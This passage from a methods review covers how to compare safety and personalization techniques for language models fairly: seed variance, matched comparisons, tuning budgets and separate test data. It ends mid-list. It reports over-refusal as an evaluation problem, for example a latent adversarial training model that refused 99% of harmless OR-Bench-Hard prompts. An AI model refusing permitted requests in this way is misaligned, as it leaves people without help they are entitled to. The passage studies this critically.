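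Testing both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because the results can be compared prompt by prompt. Suppose model A responds safely to 950 of 1,000 prompts and model B to 930, and on 30 prompts exactly one of them is safe (A on 25, B on 5). Treating the results as separate samples gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the two-point gap. Treating them as pairs gives 0.5 points, because it removes the variation in prompt difficulty that affects both models equally.

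*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of test questions from the noise in a model's answers to a given question. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the second kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. A paired test lowers this to 8 points, and a paired test on averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

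Answers to harmful prompts vary as well. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four models on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how varied the output is. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response's label changed at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Many of these changes cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts. They matter more in a paired test, where a chance refusal by one model looks like a real difference between the two models.

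Adding prompts does not remove errors that come from the judge, the model that labels the responses. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judges rate responses to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences connected with the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the overall safety estimate. In the safety and ideology tests, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. If the 1.5 points above were understated by as much, the correct figure would be between 3 and 5.

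That correction is probably too large when one judge rates both techniques, since equal leniency toward both does not change the gap between them. But a judge may favor one technique's style, for instance by counting any answer with a warning as safe. Using several judges would help reveal this.

Dominance also requires A to be at least as good as B on both scores, and failing to find a difference does not establish that. With only 20 prompts, almost any two models would look equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets equivalence bounds in advance. For example, a researcher might decide that a loss of less than one point of fit doesn't matter, and require the whole confidence interval for A's fit minus B's to lie above −1. The paper also uses a null test, which compares a model with itself to check that the procedure doesn't find differences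 where none exist.

### Repeating the fine-tuning

All these tests treat the trained model as fixed, but repeating the same training with a different random seed can produce a model that is more or less safe. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of ordinary instructions. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, Llama complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

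Every model received the same requests, so the choice of prompts can't explain the nine points. When Fraser and colleagues repeated the test on the same model, the results varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. Still, fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case. Effects this large are detectable despite the variation, but a difference of a few points between two protective techniques may not be.

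A comparison should train both techniques several times with different random seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 4 points, five runs of each technique give a standard error of about 2.5 points on the difference between their means. Reporting only the best run would overstate the result.

If each of 100 users has a separate adapter, the average safety score covers 100 training runs, and its seed noise is a tenth of a single run's. The average can then be precise even with one run per user. But each user gets only one adapter, and someone whose run turned out badly has a less safe model than the average suggests. Adding users also doesn't reduce the error from the choice of prompts if all adapters are tested on the same 200 prompts.

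### Bands around a frontier

Repeated runs usually produce different staircases. Fonseca and Fleming summarize them with three lines, which mark the levels that a quarter, half and three quarters of the runs reached at each place along the frontier. The middle line shows typical performance, and the distance between the outer lines shows how much performance varies across runs.

One study ran two genetic algorithms (search methods modeled on natural selection) 21 times each on an engineering problem and tested the difference between them at many points along the frontier. At 95% confidence, one algorithm was better at the extremes and worse in the middle. At 99% confidence, the difference in the middle was no longer significant.

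If two identical techniques are compared in 20 regions, with independent tests at the 95% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference. A researcher who searches for a region where one technique is better will therefore often find one even when no real difference exists, and should either choose the region in advance or correct for the number of tests. Claiming that a technique is better everywhere requires no such correction, because the technique has to pass every test, but does require much more data.

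The bands also describe each level of fit separately. Fonseca and Fleming point out that if half the runs reach a curve at each level of fit, half may still not reach it along its whole length. One run may do well at low fit and another at high fit. To compare whole curves, a researcher can resample the prompts, users and training runs together, recompute both curves each time, and count how often one lies above the other at every level of fit.

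### Moving along a frontier or moving it

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with direct preference optimization: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. The models acted as agents on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one task, the agent must increase a patient's drug dose but isn't told the new amount. A safe agent asks for the amount or looks for it instead of guessing.

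Plaut trained the models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on each followed by the other, and on the average of the two scores. Each version used two values of β, where a lower value lets the model move further from its starting point, and three random splits of the tasks into halves for training and testing. Two judge models rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. When a model was trained on one judge's ratings, the other judge always tested it, so it could not raise its score by exploiting the first judge's quirks.

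Averaging Plaut's results over the four models and both judges gives these scores at β = 0.05:

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Most of the safety training survived. Plaut measures this by how much of the safety gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models remains after the second stage:

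(2.24 − 1.48) / (2.39 − 1.48) ≈ 84%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 90%, and the average at β = 0.1 is also 84%. In the opposite order, safety training removed almost all of the helpfulness (11% and 4% remained, with both intervals including zero).

The second row of the table shows that training the original models on helpfulness did not make them more helpful on average. Safety may therefore have persisted partly because the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out.

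Plaut plotted each model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness, and the points lay close to one falling line that accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training produced no clear Pareto improvement, even when it rewarded both qualities at once. A random mix of the safety-only and helpfulness-only models that matched the helpfulness of the model trained on both would have a safety score of about 2.16, slightly higher than the 2.13 in the table for the model trained on both.

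Comparing two techniques at a single setting can be misleading. For example, training for safety and then helpfulness dominates the reverse order at β = 0.05. At β = 0.1, neither order dominates, because training for safety first scores higher on helpfulness (1.83 against 1.70) but lower on safety (2.05 against 2.12).

These training choices moved the models along a frontier, trading helpfulness for safety at a roughly constant rate. To move the frontier itself, a technique would have to reach a point clearly above that line with the same base model. A large gain in safety is not evidence of this unless the model stays about as helpful, because the technique may only have moved the model along the frontier.

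The tasks themselves do not set the frontier, because an agent can score 3 on both helpfulness and safety by gathering information before it acts. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.54 for helpfulness and 2.35 for safety, but it is a different model, so its scores do not show that any technique could bring the four smaller models to that level. Training on both qualities also used far less data than training on either one alone, between 2,000 and 3,600 preference pairs compared with 10,000 or more. More data or another training method might still move the frontier.

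Plaut's helpfulness score measures whether the agent completed the task, by the same standard for everyone, not per-user fit, so the trade-off could look different for individual users. Someone who likes an agent to check before it acts would probably find the safety-trained models a better fit, while someone who hates being interrupted might lose even more than the helpfulness scores suggest.

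## Comparing techniques at the same level of fit or safety

When one technique fits users better and another is safer, neither dominates. A matched comparison avoids this by holding one score equal. If two techniques are equally safe, the one with the higher fit dominates at that level of safety.

Suppose a developer needs a safety score of 90. The researcher adjusts each technique until it scores about 90 and then compares fit. One technique has a fit of 68 and a safety of 92 at one setting, and a fit of 74 and a safety of 88 at the next. A straight line between these points gives a fit of 71 at a safety of 90. If another technique reaches only 65 at that safety, it is six points behind. The safety scores have to match closely because each additional point of safety on this line lowers fit by 1.5 points. A two-point difference in safety could therefore produce a three-point difference in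 fit on its own.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compare methods for steering a model toward a personality trait by matching them on coherence. Stronger steering makes the trait more visible but the text less coherent. For each method, they run a binary search over steering strength until coherence is close to a target, then interpolate the trait score between the nearest levels of coherence above and below it. No single setting produces the interpolated score, but randomly mixing the two neighboring settings would reach it on average. Neither trait expression nor coherence measures per-user fit or safety, but the same steps would work for scores that do.

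As with a λ sweep, the researcher should retest the chosen setting on fresh prompts. For some tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used their full evaluation set to select one strength per method, and they acknowledge that this may make the results too optimistic. For their main comparison they drew whole curves, so they didn't have to select a single strength.

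*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods at the same steering angle, which is how far each method is meant to turn the model's activations. Two methods can use the same angle and still change the model's behavior by different amounts, so matching angles is not a substitute for matching fit or safety scores.

### The level can decide the winner

Where two curves cross, the result depends on the level the researcher picks. Heyman and Vandeputte report trait expression at two levels. One is a coherence of 80 out of 100. The other is the average coherence of prompting, which has no adjustable strength, so the other methods have to match it. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B:

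| Method | Trait expression at coherence 80 | At prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant steering, vector from average activations | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Constant steering, trained vector | 69.5 | 51.8 |
| Steering with a separate strength for each token | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

Which of the two constant methods ranks higher depends on the column, so a researcher who reported only one column would have named a clear winner and missed the reversal.

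The table also shows how comparing techniques at different levels of coherence can mislead. Heyman and Vandeputte observe that steering with a separate strength for each token, at a coherence of 80, expresses the trait more strongly than prompting does (83.3 against 71.6), but the prompting score comes from a different level of coherence. When steering is compared at the same coherence as prompting, prompting leads by almost 11 points.

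Researchers should choose the level of fit or safety for the comparison before they see the curves, because otherwise they could pick the one at which their own technique wins. They should base it on the intended use, for example by taking the base model's safety minus the largest loss the developer would accept. If no single level is an obvious choice, they can choose two or three in advance and report the results at each.

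### Matching by mixing weights

Unlearning methods make a trained model forget chosen data, but they usually damage other knowledge too. To compare these methods, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) blends the model's weights from before and after unlearning. The same interpolation can serve as a control for a λ sweep. A binary search looks for the largest share of the altered weights that preserves at least a fraction τ of the original model's score on the knowledge it should keep, with τ set to 0.95 for one model and 0.90 for the other. The paper then compares how much of the targeted knowledge remains. The scores for retained and targeted knowledge are both high when the model can complete an answer word for word from a short beginning.

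In one test, Llama-2-7B had to forget 5% of a set of facts about fictional authors. The original model scored 0.83 on the facts to keep and 0.77 on those to forget. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the targeted answers less likely, reduced both scores to zero and so ruined the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler method, reduced them to 0.50 and 0.09. Neither result dominates the other. Wang and colleagues then blended each model with the original at three values of τ:

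| τ | Gradient ascent: kept / still remembered | NPO: kept / still remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.54 / 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 / 0.16 | 0.64 / 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.12 |

At τ = 0.9, NPO is far better. Gradient ascent retained slightly more of the other facts, but that doesn't explain the gap. By a linear estimate between its last two points, it would still retain about 0.62 of the targeted facts when it retained 0.72 of the others.

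Wang and colleagues write that the ranking is the same at every τ, but in these results gradient ascent leaves less of the targeted knowledge than NPO at τ = 0.4 and 0.6. NPO also kept much more of the other knowledge at those levels, so the ranking isn't clearly reversed. Blending with the original model can only weaken a method, and NPO at full strength already kept 0.50, well above the 0.33 that τ = 0.4 requires. The same could happen in personalization if a gentle technique stays far above the safety floor even at its strongest setting. A comparison of fit alone would then not count the extra safety.

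To compare personalization techniques, a researcher would blend each adapted model with the base model until it kept, say, 95% of the base model's safety, and then compare how well the blended models fit each user. This needs no retraining and works for any technique that changes the weights. A technique that uses prompts or memories needs a different adjustment, such as changing the number of memories it retrieves.

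Blending two sets of weights produces only the models on the line between them, and a technique may have better settings off that line. Wang and colleagues found this with an unlearning method that uses a KL penalty. After five passes through the data and blending, the model retained 0.095 of the targeted facts. After three passes and blending, it retained only 0.005 of them and slightly more of the rest (0.75 against 0.72). A matched comparison therefore ranks only the models that the researchers trained, and a different training run could change the ranking.

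### Techniques that miss the target

A researcher can also set limits on several scores at once. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of fictional people and then tried to make them forget some of these. Before the reported runs, Kaleem fixed a target band with three conditions:

- the model names the right city for the forgotten people at most 15% of the time (chance is about 8%)
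- accuracy on the people it should remember is at least 80% of what it was
- perplexity on ordinary sentences is at most 1.2 times what it was

Kaleem kept the earliest checkpoint that met all three conditions and excluded any run that never did.

Few runs of the standard methods reached the band. On GPT-2 Small, NPO reached it with two of three random seeds. Gradient difference, which adds to gradient ascent a term for retaining other knowledge, never reached it on either model. A third method, RMU, reached it only on Qwen3-0.6B, after Kaleem extended training from 600 to 1,500 steps. No NPO setting worked on Qwen3 at first, so Kaleem raised the perplexity limit to 1.35 for a second round and reported those models separately. A pre-set band is meant to prevent moving a limit after seeing results, but readers can leave these models out because Kaleem labels them.

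Failure to reach the band is a useful result because it shows that the technique, as trained, did not deliver the required combination. Excluding failed runs makes the remaining ones look more typical than they are. The GPT-2 results for NPO come from the two runs that worked, but a developer who trains a model once may get one that fails. Comparisons should report the share of runs that reach the target alongside the scores.

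Sometimes two techniques have no shared level at which to compare them. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied two ways of suppressing sycophancy and hallucination. Inference-time steering subtracts a trait's vector while the model generates text. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning, so that training shifts the weights less towards the trait, and removes it afterwards. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering to the original models, which showed the traits at rates of 4% to 34%, and reduced those rates to below 6%. They applied preventative steering to fine-tuning that otherwise produced rates of 89% to 100%, and even the strongest setting left rates of 28% to 95%. The two methods' ranges did not overlap for any combination of model and trait, so the methods could not be matched on trait expression.

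The gap comes largely from the different starting models. If both methods were applied to the same fine-tuned model, their curves would share at least one point, the unsteered model. Without an overlap, the researcher can report both curves but should not extend either one to meet the other. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on hallucination data, preventative steering lowered its harmful-response rate from 61.0% to 14.5% as the steering strength rose to 2.25, but the rate rose again to 22.0% at a strength of 3. Extrapolating from the earlier points would have missed that increase. A binary search, such as GradShield's search for a data cut-off, can also go wrong on a curve that changes direction.

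The audit also shows why matching models on one safety test may not be enough. When Tang and colleagues applied preventative steering against sycophancy to Qwen2.5-14B, the harmful-response rate on HarmBench was 48% both without steering and at full strength, but on the unsafe prompts in XSTest it rose from 42% to 59%. A comparison matched on HarmBench would treat these two models as equally safe. A band like Kaleem's, with a separate limit for each test, would detect the difference.

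### Stopping a rival method early

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general safety training method that teaches a model to disagree with 66 short statements about personality, such as "I insult people", even while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. The main competing method, latent adversarial training (LAT), applies the same kind of disturbance but trains on thousands of harmful requests paired with refusals.

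Merzouk and colleagues stopped training LAT when its scores on general ability tests began to fall. They note that this makes LAT less safe than in its original paper. They stopped their own method at step 30 for the same reason.

The rule is reasonable because LAT's original safety score came with a different amount of training and perhaps a different loss of ability. Comparing that score with the score of a model that had kept its abilities would have meant comparing the methods at different levels. Merzouk and colleagues also applied the rule to both methods and disclosed how it affected LAT.

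The comparison uses the safest point at which ability is "statistically unaffected", which is less precise than a fixed limit because it depends on how noisy the tests are. With a noisier test, a method can train for longer before its loss of ability becomes significant. A limit set in advance, such as a loss of at most one point, would avoid this. LAT also alternates safety training with training on harmless data to restore the model's abilities, so an early dip might have been temporary. Reporting LAT at its original settings as an additional point would have shown what LAT lost by being stopped early.

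The ability tests also missed a large difference in over-refusal. At the chosen checkpoints, LAT refused 99% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 66% for the new method and 53% for the base model. The two methods were therefore not equally useful, despite their similar scores on exams and math. LAT's over-refusal probably also lowered its harmful-response rate. Matching the methods on over-refusal as well would have required stopping LAT even earlier. The early stop was a fair way to compare the methods at similar general ability, but LAT's result does not show the best safety it can achieve.

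Merzouk and colleagues also compared variants of their own method at the same level of safety, measuring each variant's general ability at the point where its harmful-response rate fell to 5%. The same test against LAT would have been a useful check, because a conclusion that holds whether methods are matched on safety or on general ability depends less on where training stopped.

### One setting for everyone or one for each user

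The closest example to personalization matches how strongly a model expresses a personality. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave Llama-3.1-8B several personas, either through the system prompt or through steering. A difference in safety could simply have meant that steering produced a stronger persona, so they first matched the two methods on harmless questions:

1. The model answered 50 everyday prompts under each persona, with prompting and with steering at five strengths.
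2. A judge model rated the personality traits in each answer from −2 to 2, relative to a neutral assistant.
3. Li and colleagues chose the one steering strength that brought the ratings closest to those for prompting, averaged over three personas.

They then sent harmful requests at that strength. The mean harmful-response rate was 59.2% with steering and 25.5% with prompting.

The match was only approximate. At the chosen strength, the two methods' ratings differed by an average of 0.22, but the gap was 0.41 for a conscientious and cooperative persona and 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. A weaker setting would have reduced the largest gap to 0.33 but widened the others. Li and colleagues do not report the direction of the gaps, so it is unclear which method expressed the conscientious persona more strongly.

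Per-user fit raises the same problem with many more people. Suppose two techniques both have an average fit of 70, but one gives two users 80 and 60 while the other gives both 70. Neither user has the same fit under both techniques, so a difference in safety could come from how each technique spreads fit across users. To avoid this, the researcher would choose a setting of each technique for each user so that the user's fit matches, then compare safety user by user.

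Matching fit for each user is difficult because most people supply few choices. If a model predicts 70% of a user's 50 held-out choices, the standard error is about 6.5 points, which is too large for a close match. Safety is easier to match because every user's model can answer the same 1,000 harmful prompts, which gives a standard error of about one point when safety is 90%. After matching safety, the researcher can average fit over users. With 100 users, the standard error of that average is about 0.65 points.

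A safety floor also keeps every user in the comparison. If the floor is three points below the base model's safety, the base model always meets it, so a user for whom no adapted version is safe enough gets the base model's fit. With a fixed fit target, a technique may not reach the target for some users. If one technique reaches it for 95 of 100 users and another for only 60, comparing them only on users for whom both succeed leaves out the 40 users the weaker technique failed.

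Retesting on fresh prompts matters even more when each user has a separate setting. If the researcher always picks the strongest adaptation that passes the safety floor, some settings can pass by luck. Those lucky passes all make the models look safer than they are, so averaging over more users doesn't remove the error.

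## When one technique has been tuned harder than another

A comparison between techniques matched on fit or safety is still unfair if the researchers searched much harder for good settings of one of them. Researchers often try many settings of their own technique but run the others at default settings or at settings from earlier papers. The new technique may then dominate only because it had a larger *tuning budget*, the number of settings tried before its results were reported. For example, Entesari and Fazlyab tuned their method on one of their three test tasks but took the other techniques' settings from the original papers where they could. With one of those techniques, AsFT, the model might have learned more on their math task at a smaller λ.

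### Ordinary fine-tuning with better settings

Most studies of safety-preserving techniques use ordinary fine-tuning as the baseline, so tuning it badly makes all of those techniques look better than they are. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) tests how much difference the settings of ordinary fine-tuning make. Its experiments concern instruction tuning on benign data, not adaptation to individual users.

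They took their default settings from an earlier study that had found a loss of safety after benign fine-tuning. They then varied three settings:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update
- the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes at once
- gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update

Tuning for Llama-2-7B-Chat covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batch sizes from 16 to 256, and gradient accumulation over 1 to 20 batches. Gentler settings slow learning, so those runs made more passes through the data to compensate.

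The main training sets were Dolly, with about 15,000 instructions and answers, and Alpaca, with about 50,000. Kim and colleagues measured utility on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers to general instructions from 1 to 10. For safety, they sent the model 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and counted a response as harmful if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". Each cell below gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's utility, then its harmful-response rate.

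| Training | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default settings | 4.46 / 16.0% | 4.98 / 18.5% |
| Ordinary, tuned settings | 4.89 / 4.6% | 4.67 / 8.1% |
| With safety examples mixed in | 4.30 / 4.8% | 4.97 / 9.8% |
| With weight averaging | 4.33 / 2.7% | 5.38 / 3.1% |

On Dolly, ordinary fine-tuning with tuned settings dominates mixing in safety examples, and it needs no safety data. Mixing looks strong when compared with the default settings, because it removes more than two thirds of the harmful responses with a small loss in utility. On Alpaca, neither technique dominates the other.

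The drop from 16.0% to 4.6%, or from 83 harmful responses to 24, is far too large to be chance. GPT-4o's harmfulness ratings also rank the four kinds of training in the same order on both datasets. The utility scores are less reliable. Kim and colleagues report 3.88 in one table and 4.46 in another for what seems to be the same default model on Dolly, so the smaller differences in utility may not be meaningful.

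Their explanation is that a model stays safe only within a limited region around its original weights, and large updates can push it outside that region. When they added random noise to the weights, safety disappeared while utility was still falling slowly. Models whose weights had moved further during fine-tuning also tended to give more harmful responses.

Weight averaging is meant to keep the model near its starting point. After each update, the method computes

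new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

where η is a number between 0 and 1. In a test of three values on Dolly, the harmful-response rate was 10.2% at η = 0.01, 2.7% at 0.25 and zero at 0.4, but at 0.4 utility fell to 3.29. So this method was tuned too. Its lead over tuned fine-tuning on Dolly is only ten prompts (14 harmful responses against 24), which could be chance, though the lead on Alpaca is larger.

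The formula also doesn't explain the benefit. At η = 0.25, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten updates, so the average should be almost identical to the current weights. The actual procedure probably differs from the formula. The paper also gives η as 0.1 for the main experiments but 0.25 in the test of different values, so anyone who borrows the method should run their own search for η.

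Tuning helped other models less completely. When the models were trained on Dolly, tuning cut the harmful-response rate from 63.5% to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3, while weight averaging reached 3.1% and 1.5%. Tuning also lowered scores on complex but harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points in all three models, which may indicate over-refusal. The tuned Llama model still answered 49% of the jailbreak prompts unsafely, compared with 58% at default settings.

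Fine-tuning Llama-2 on Dolly with a LoRA adapter, instead of updating all the model's weights, gave a harmful-response rate of 3.7%, slightly below the rate for full fine-tuning with tuned settings. A personalization technique that protects safety should therefore have to beat a plain per-user adapter, not only full fine-tuning at default settings.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), full fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples raised the harmful-response rate of a Llama 3 model to 75.4%, while acquired skills declined much less. Kim and colleagues show that poor settings cause some of the safety loss reported after benign fine-tuning, but their results don't establish how much would remain with better settings on other models and data.

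### Why a longer search produces a better winner

Suppose two techniques are identical and their scores vary between runs in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The more runs a researcher makes, the higher the best one will be:

| Runs | Average lead of the best run over the technique's mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 40 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 |

The best of 40 runs therefore beats the best of 4 by about 2.3 points on average. Each of the 44 runs is equally likely to be the best overall, so the technique with 40 runs wins 91% of such comparisons.

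Requiring a technique to win on both fit and safety gives less protection against unequal tuning than one might expect. If two techniques are identical and the two scores vary independently, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 40 runs of the first will beat a single run of the second on both scores. A researcher could report that winning run as evidence of dominance even though neither technique is better.

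Some of the variation between runs may be luck, such as a favorable random seed or an easy set of test prompts, and the rest may come from real differences between settings. Suppose each accounts for half of the variance. If the researcher retrains both winners with new seeds and tests them on fresh prompts, the average gap shrinks from 2.3 points to about 1.1. The remaining gap is a real difference between the two chosen settings, but it isn't evidence that the technique is better, because the researcher would probably have found an equally good setting for the rival with 40 tries.

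The researcher therefore needs both a retest, to remove the effect of luck, and an equal search, to give each technique the same chance of being tuned well.

### Choosing and testing on separate data

To allow a retest on fresh prompts, the researcher splits the evaluation data before tuning into a validation set for choosing the setting and a test set used only for the final scores. If the claim is about the technique rather than one particular model, the researcher also needs to retrain with new seeds.

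Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of skipping this separation. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight designs on each of five classification tasks, none of which measured safety. For each design, they repeatedly drew 30 random settings and picked the best one using either validation data or the test data.

Selecting on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on an image task with a large test set, but by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a language task with a much smaller one. Giving this advantage to one design at a time moved 18 of the 40 designs up in rank, while giving it to all of them changed the rank of only 2, which had been almost level with their neighbors.

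Using the test set for every technique may therefore leave the ranking intact, but it still inflates the scores, which matters to a developer who needs a safety score of at least 90 and not just the safest technique available. Fregonara and colleagues also gave every design 30 settings, so their result isn't evidence that the ranking holds when some designs get more settings than others.

Per-user tuning is particularly prone to inflated scores because the test sets are small. With 50 held-out choices, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the best of ten equally good settings would score about 10 points too high on average if their errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because every setting is tested on the same choices. Adding users doesn't remove the bias, so it is better to choose one setting on one group of users and report its results on another.

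The same bias affects techniques that change the prompt instead of the weights. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines it in software that searches for better prompts, and judges each way of reporting scores by whether it correctly identifies the better of the tuned and default versions. This standard is useful for personalization, where the main question is often whether a tuned user profile is better than none.

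### Plotting the best result against the number of settings tried

A single best score doesn't reveal how much searching it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose plotting the expected best validation score against the number of settings tried. The plot needs no extra training, because it uses all the runs from a random search instead of only the winner. For *n* settings, the estimate is:

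expected best = sum over observed scores *v* of *v* × [P(score ≤ *v*)ⁿ − P(score < *v*)ⁿ]

The probabilities are the shares of runs at or below each score. The part in brackets is the probability that *v* is the highest of *n* random draws.

Suppose five runs score 60, 64, 66, 68 and 72. With one try, the expected score is their mean, 66. With two tries, the chance that the best score is 72 is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Doing the same calculation for the other scores gives an expected best of 68.2. With five tries, the expected best is 70.5.

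Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice. In the example, averaging the better score in each of the ten possible pairs of different runs gives 68.8 instead of 68.2. The gap grows as *n* approaches the number of runs, so the right-hand end of such a curve is the least reliable.

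Which technique does better can depend on how many settings are tried for each. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a small neural network, using both to classify film reviews by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, but the neural network overtook it with more. A developer who can run only three tries for each new base model should compare techniques at three tries, even if the published winner needed 50.

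They also reran a comparison from an earlier paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A simple word-overlap baseline matched its published score after about 2 tuning tries, and the new model after about 20. With more tuning, every model substantially beat its published score, and which model came first depended on the tuning budget.

The method was designed for one score but can be adapted to two. The researcher sets a safety floor, counts any run below it as having the base model's fit, and plots the expected best fit against the number of settings tried. The plot shows how much searching each technique needs to find a setting that is both safe and well fitted. The formula applies only if the runs are independent, so the settings must be drawn at random and not adjusted in light of earlier runs.

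### Does the learning rate change the ranking?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including math, coding and translation, at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate generally produced better task accuracy but a larger loss of safety. Changing the learning rate therefore mostly moved these models along a frontier, whereas Kim and colleagues found settings that greatly improved safety at similar utility.

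The amount of training may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, so their models may have learned too little at the low learning rate. Kim and colleagues gave their gentler settings more passes. Training longer at the low rate might have kept more safety at the same accuracy, but the DataRx experiments didn't include this.

DataRx is a method for choosing safety examples to mix into the training data, favoring prompts that the model currently answers unsafely. Zhang and colleagues compare it with other methods only at the higher learning rate. For Llama 3, with one safety example from the BeaverTails dataset for every 100 task examples, the average harmful-response rate was 59.2% when they chose the examples at random and 13.7% with DataRx. Without any safety examples it was 20.2%, so most of DataRx's advantage over random choice comes from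 the random examples making the model less safe. The comparison leaves out ordinary fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, which would be another strong baseline because it loses less safety and needs no safety data.

Evidence from image generation suggests that rankings can survive a change of learning rate. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) took text-to-image models that various methods had made safer, fine-tuned them on harmless images and measured how well their safety survived. It varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001 for a representative group of methods. Higher rates generally reduced safety more, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

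This supports using one learning rate for that test, with some reservations. The main experiments used the highest rate in the range, although the paper describes it as the middle, so it is unknown whether the ranking would hold at higher rates. The ranking did change with the kind of fine-tuning. UCE kept the second-most safety of 11 methods when Alam and colleagues updated the whole image-generating network, but came seventh when they trained LoRA adapters.

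The learning rate in *SPQR* is also a setting of the later fine-tuning, not of the safety methods being compared. The methods keep the same ranking under stronger and weaker fine-tuning, but that ranking might change if each method's own settings were optimized separately.

### When shared settings are fair

Shared settings are appropriate when they are part of the test. To find out which base model stays safest through later personalization, researchers should apply the same personalization to every base model, ideally at several strengths. Untuned defaults are also reasonable for testing how a technique performs without tuning, as when a developer has thousands of users and no time to adjust each model. The conclusion should then cover only the technique's performance at its default settings.

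Unequal tuning can be harmless if it favors the technique that loses. Dodge and colleagues point out that when a technique with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, tuning the winner further won't reverse the result. If the technique with the larger budget wins, the cause could be the technique, the budget or both.

A separate search is necessary when a setting affects the techniques differently. Suppose technique A restrains weight changes and technique B doesn't, and the researcher compares their fit at a safety of 90:

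| Learning rate | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 64 | 68 |
| High | 71 | 66 |

B wins by four points at the low rate, and A wins by five at the high rate. When each technique uses its own best rate, A wins by three. Comparing them at any shared rate would give the wrong margin, and comparing them at the low rate would also give the wrong winner.

Using the same settings for every technique does not by itself make a comparison fair, particularly if those settings were chosen while developing one of the techniques. In *FON* (2026), which introduces a new language model design, all the models use settings chosen while developing FON. The paper acknowledges that it did not remove any resulting bias.

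*Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) retunes the learning rate of each competing method for every training length, using validation data to choose among five values from one-tenth to ten times the published default. The paper's new method still leads the best competing method by 0.7 to 1.0 points, which is stronger evidence than a larger lead over untuned methods would have been. The study of KL budgets by Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tuned each training method with a search of similar size.

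Giving each technique the same number of tries still only roughly equalizes the tuning effort. Ten tries may cover the useful range of a technique with one setting but only a small part of the range of one with four. Researchers also know from experience which ranges suit an established technique, and they may have tried dozens of versions of a new one before the official search began. Dodge and colleagues doubt that any simple method can make such comparisons fair, and concentrate on reporting what was done. A final test on a model and a group of users that played no part in development would reveal some of the advantage not reflected in the official count.

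### What a paper should report

For each technique, including the rivals, readers need four pieces of information:

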